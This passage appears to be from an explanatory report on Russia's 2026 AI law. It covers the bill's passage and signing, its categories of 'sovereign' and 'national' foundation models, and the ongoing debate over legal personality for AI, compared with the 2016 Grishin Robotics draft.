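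A draft law on AI appeared in March 2026, and on June 25 the government submitted a bill to the Duma, probably a later version of that draft. Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister in charge, described the bill as in effect the "starting point" for regulating AI in Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Government Submits Bill on Support for Neural Networks to the Duma* (2026). Arkhipov and Naumov had described their own draft in almost the same words nine years earlier.

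The Duma passed the bill on July 8 and the upper house approved it on July 17, Kuznetsov (2026) reported in *Putin Signs Law Laying the Legal Basis for AI Development in Russia*. President Vladimir Putin's signature was announced on July 26. The law was due to take effect in September, and some provisions on March 1, 2027, according to Melnikova (2026) in *The Duma Has Passed a Law Regulating AI Technologies*.

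The new law covers large foundation models, the general-purpose AI programs that write text, make pictures and analyse data. Goncharuk (2026), in *Putin Signs Framework Law on Regulating AI*, describes two favoured categories: "sovereign" models, which may use only Russian components, and "national" models, which may also include open foreign ones. Both must conform to Russian law and to "traditional spiritual and moral values". The law therefore deals mainly with software, which the 2016 draft covered only as part of a robot. News accounts of the new law do not mention legal personality for machines.

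Russian lawyers are still arguing about that question. Uvarkin (2026) argues in *The Autonomy of a Person and the Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the law will not recognise AI systems as legal persons.

Grishin does not appear to have taken part in any of this after 2016. Dentons' press releases from 2017 and 2018 mention Grishin Robotics only as the client for the original draft, and Naumov and Neznamov wrote the convention.
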